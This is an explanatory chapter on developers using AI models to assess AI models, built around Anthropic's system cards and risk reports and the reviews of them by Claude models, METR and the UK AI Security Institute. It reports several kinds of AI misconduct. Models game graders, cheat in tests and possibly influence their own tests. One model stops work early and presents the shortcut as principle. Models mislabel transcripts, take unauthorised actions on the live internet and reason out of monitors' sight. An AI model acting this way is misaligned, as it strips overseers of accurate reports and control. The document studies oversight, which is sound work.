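The adviser must not select the sample or be told in advance which recommendations are in it. It also should not decide which recommendations have high stakes. Even people may misjudge the stakes, because an important mistake can enter through a routine task. The error about the river crossing could have started as one line in a map update that nobody thought worth checking. Officials should therefore consider how many later decisions depend on a piece of data, as well as how much harm it could do on its own.

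Some checks require less expertise than others. An official needs no training in health planning to visit a river or count the patients in a waiting room. But she may know much less than the AI about whether larger clinics will improve people's health over ten years, and the ministry may not find anyone who is both independent of the AI and better informed. The ministry can still make a smaller decision by closing two clinics instead of eleven and choosing buildings it could reopen.

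## A documented case: a developer's AI models help assess its AI models

AI developers face a decision like the ministry's each time they finish a model. They need to know what the model can do and whether it behaves as they intended. Anthropic increasingly uses its own models to find out, including the one it is testing, and it described this practice in a series of reports in 2026. Anthropic's leadership is the decision-maker, and the recommendation is that a model is safe enough to release.

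One reason for using AI is the amount of material to read. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. Tools running on the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised the records and rated how worrying each one was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and records. The whole assessment took more than a hundred hours of experts' time. A hundred hours spread over 300,000 records would allow 1.2 seconds for each.

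### A model that debugged its own tests

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company warned that a *misaligned* model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

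A model could also spoil a test by accident. Like the clinic AI that drops patchy returns, it might throw out cases that look broken, some of which are really its own failures. Staff would see only that the score had improved.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

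Critics can object that finding no evidence of hidden goals means little if the model helped repair the tests used to look for them, since a model that had such goals and could hide them might have produced the same result. The objection's strength depends on which tests the model worked on. Anthropic mentioned software for measuring what the model can do. It looked for hidden goals in a separate assessment, which also used outside testers and methods for inspecting the model's internal workings. But it didn't specify which tests Opus 4.6 had debugged, so outsiders can't tell how many of them were also used in the hidden-goals assessment. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything.

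The argument from training doesn't depend on those tests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, supports the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It reached this view after Anthropic shared unpublished details of the training.

Even here, Anthropic relied partly on a language model, which had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff did a basic check of those. METR recommended that important reviews like this use several different models, and ideally have people verify the results, in case one model misses something or models collude.

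Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives another reason for caution. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including loopholes that let a model earn a reward without doing the work. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with such loopholes. In simulations, that model would take harmful actions to succeed at a task, while the released models the researchers tested did not misbehave to the same degree.

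The argument from training therefore depends on Anthropic's ability to find faulty tasks, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months before this overhaul. In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged a faulty task, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm and the task stayed in training for longer. Adding human review can make an AI check less reliable if reviewers overrule correct warnings.

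### Mythos Preview reviews the report on Opus 4.8

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, check whether the Opus 4.7 system card was honest. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the resulting review, which found that Anthropic had disclosed the concerns its staff discussed most. The review also said that staff had put the assessment together under "real time pressure".

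Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8 and described how it worked. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the section on whether Opus 4.8 was misaligned, along with access to many internal chat channels, which contained the vast majority of staff discussion of the assessment. Mythos Preview could also hand parts of the work to other AI agents.

Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the discussions and look for material misrepresentations and important omissions rather than typos. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that the company could publish. The opinion had to leave out commercially sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, and claims that the company wasn't ready to stand behind.

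Mythos Preview called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and found no false statements. Anthropic had prominently reported that Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how its work would be graded, the trend that worried its staff most. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model considered how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

The review also named some gaps:

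- Anthropic had concluded that this speculation did not affect the model's outward behaviour, but none of its tests looked specifically for a model that games its training.
- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Anthropic could have connected users' reports of this more clearly with evidence from inside the model that it may have known it was taking a shortcut.
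- Anthropic needed to confirm that one claim about late training was true of the version it was about to release.

Anthropic considered the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of whether the model games its training.

Asking an AI to compare two sets of documents is more useful than asking it whether a model is safe. If staff had worried about a problem but left it out of the draft, the chat records would show this, whatever Mythos Preview thought of Opus 4.8. But the review could not expose a problem that nobody had noticed, because neither the draft nor the discussions would mention it. Some of what the staff knew came from Opus 4.7's summaries of training records, so anything Opus 4.7 overlooked might be missing from both. A model might also misreport on purpose. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models mislabelled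 transcripts to influence what happened later.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of how often such a review misses an omission (*b* in the approval formula). It could estimate *b* by deleting a different known concern from each of a dozen copies of a draft and counting how many deletions the reviewer misses.

Anthropic discovered one fault in the reviewer. Unless told otherwise, Claude found information about its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one instead of starting afresh. Readers of both cards would have seen two favourable reviews, but the second was false confirmation because it largely repeated the first.

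Anthropic responded by asking Mythos Preview not to read discussions of earlier reviews and telling it where it might come across them. Blocking its access to those discussions would be safer, since a request works only if the reviewer complies. A ministry that asks an AI to review its clinics every year should block the AI's access to last year's review.

### A longer report and a more critical review

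Anthropic included a section on Claude's review in another system card in June 2026. In August it extended the practice to its Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from all its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a newer model, Mythos 5, access to internal chat channels, documents and the company's code, then asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or needlessly concealed anything.

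The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first declared its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models. It called the report candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative about whether the models were aligned. It thought Anthropic could have published a less detailed version.

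Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It conceded that the first two deserved more detail, which it would have added with more time. Outsiders can't judge whether the redacted incident is as important as Mythos 5 thought, but they now know to ask about it.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shares one of the worries in Claude's review, that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to steer its training towards good results, even unintentionally. Thezvi thinks Anthropic dismissed this worry too easily.

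The August report also corrected the one from February. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test those models. In February, Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk. It now rates the risk from its models at that time as low rather than very low. An AI that compared the February draft with staff discussions would probably have missed the problem too, since the staff writing the report had not thought of it.

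To look for misuse, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written in about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

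This gives some idea of how many flags were false alarms, but not of how much Sonnet 5 missed. The deliberate tests could help estimate that, as planted images do at airports. If Anthropic knows which tests contained dangerous biology, the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged would show how well it detects such material.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but had become less certain of them. According to Mythos 5, senior staff had disagreed about the change. Anthropic kept the higher rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year.

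### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic began publishing outside reviews of such reports before it published Claude's. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) included a review by others at Anthropic and an independent one by METR.

For its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

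However, METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. The value of a clean result depends on this claim being true. METR expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

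Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with one published experiment, which had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. The correction made the model look slightly less dangerous, but made METR expect more undetected errors in the other experiments. Nobody has linked this error to the model's debugging work, but it shows that mistakes can get through when a company tests a model in a hurry.

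Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes between the models might be too large for this argument to provide much assurance. In July, Anthropic made a similar comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. These comparisons save work, but a later assessment may repeat any mistake in the earlier one.

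METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research and development, which concerns AI that could do researchers' work and so speed up dangerous advances. Opus 4.6 had reached the limits of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

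METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the survey's faults. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen that answer, even though 40% is not a low risk. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable.

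Five people at first gave higher answers; three thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify what they meant. Four then changed their answers, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR mentions no similar follow-up with people who had given the reassuring answer. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

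Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR had only Anthropic's account, and it repeated the mistake in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers. It learned only later that one had not.

When METR first reviewed the section, it found that the report's evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because its own tests supported that view, and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key area of research during months of public use.

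METR then updated its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The main correction was to state clearly that one person had never answered directly. METR dropped its objection to how Anthropic had presented the survey but still considered the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic later drew on outside tests of this kind, reporting in the card for Fable 5.1 that METR's tests were consistent with its own view that the model remained well below its human researchers. But the difficulty that led to the survey remains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about an unreleased model than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvement.

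Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 reviews. It removed nothing from the review of the research section, and METR reworded one minor point in the other review. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive details. Until then, favourable reviews are weaker evidence than they look, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have blocked harsher ones. A critical review is more convincing because Anthropic could have stopped it and did not.

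### Tests that Anthropic did not run

An outside tester can find things missing from both a company's report and its internal discussions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests Claude models itself. According to Anthropic, the institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

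Five days earlier Anthropic had reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in another organisation's environment. A disclosure by OpenAI had prompted Anthropic to look for them. Until then it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Thezvi asks whether a company that missed these incidents until it went looking would notice other dangerous behaviour, which seems a fair question. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents.

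After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking testers to adopt stricter precautions. The pause was probably sensible, but it shows that even testers who design their own tests depend on the developer for early access.

Testers may also learn less from what models write as they work through a problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

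Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examined how transparent and verifiable the documents were but didn't test the models. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its own safeguards. Rivals may have just as many problems and rely just as much on their own models, but critics have less to find when a company discloses less.

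### Who chose the questions

| Reviewer and subject | What it could see | Who chose the scope | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, on the Opus 4.8 assessment | Draft and many internal discussions | Anthropic | Broadly accurate, with some gaps |
| Mythos 5, on the August Risk Report | Draft, internal discussions, documents and code | Anthropic | Largely faithful, but too reassuring in one section |
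| METR, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to its questions, its own tests | METR, within Anthropic's report | Risk very low, but unsure whether the model could hide its goals |
| METR, on automated research | Report section, unpublished details, its own tests | METR, within that section | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Mythos 5 | The model's behaviour in its tests | The institute | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

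The two Claude models could search Anthropic's internal discussions, which METR could not. But METR and the institute had evidence that the company had not produced, and METR needed that evidence to reach its conclusion about automated research. A stronger review would give outsiders who run their own tests the kind of access that Mythos 5 had.

The limited scope also restricted what reviewers could find. METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic later had to correct its account of that risk. A broader review might still have missed the unfiltered platforms, because Anthropic had not mentioned them and METR would have had to ask.

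Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, could order a review with a wider scope. The Next Web reports that the trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not asked for one in August. Thezvi thinks it should demand one next time at the latest.

Such an audit would be more independent than METR's reviews if the trust chose the reviewers and their questions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not veto publication. This would bring it closer to the separation the law requires between companies and their auditors. The reviewers could start with the incident Anthropic redacted and a list of the tests Opus 4.6 helped to debug.
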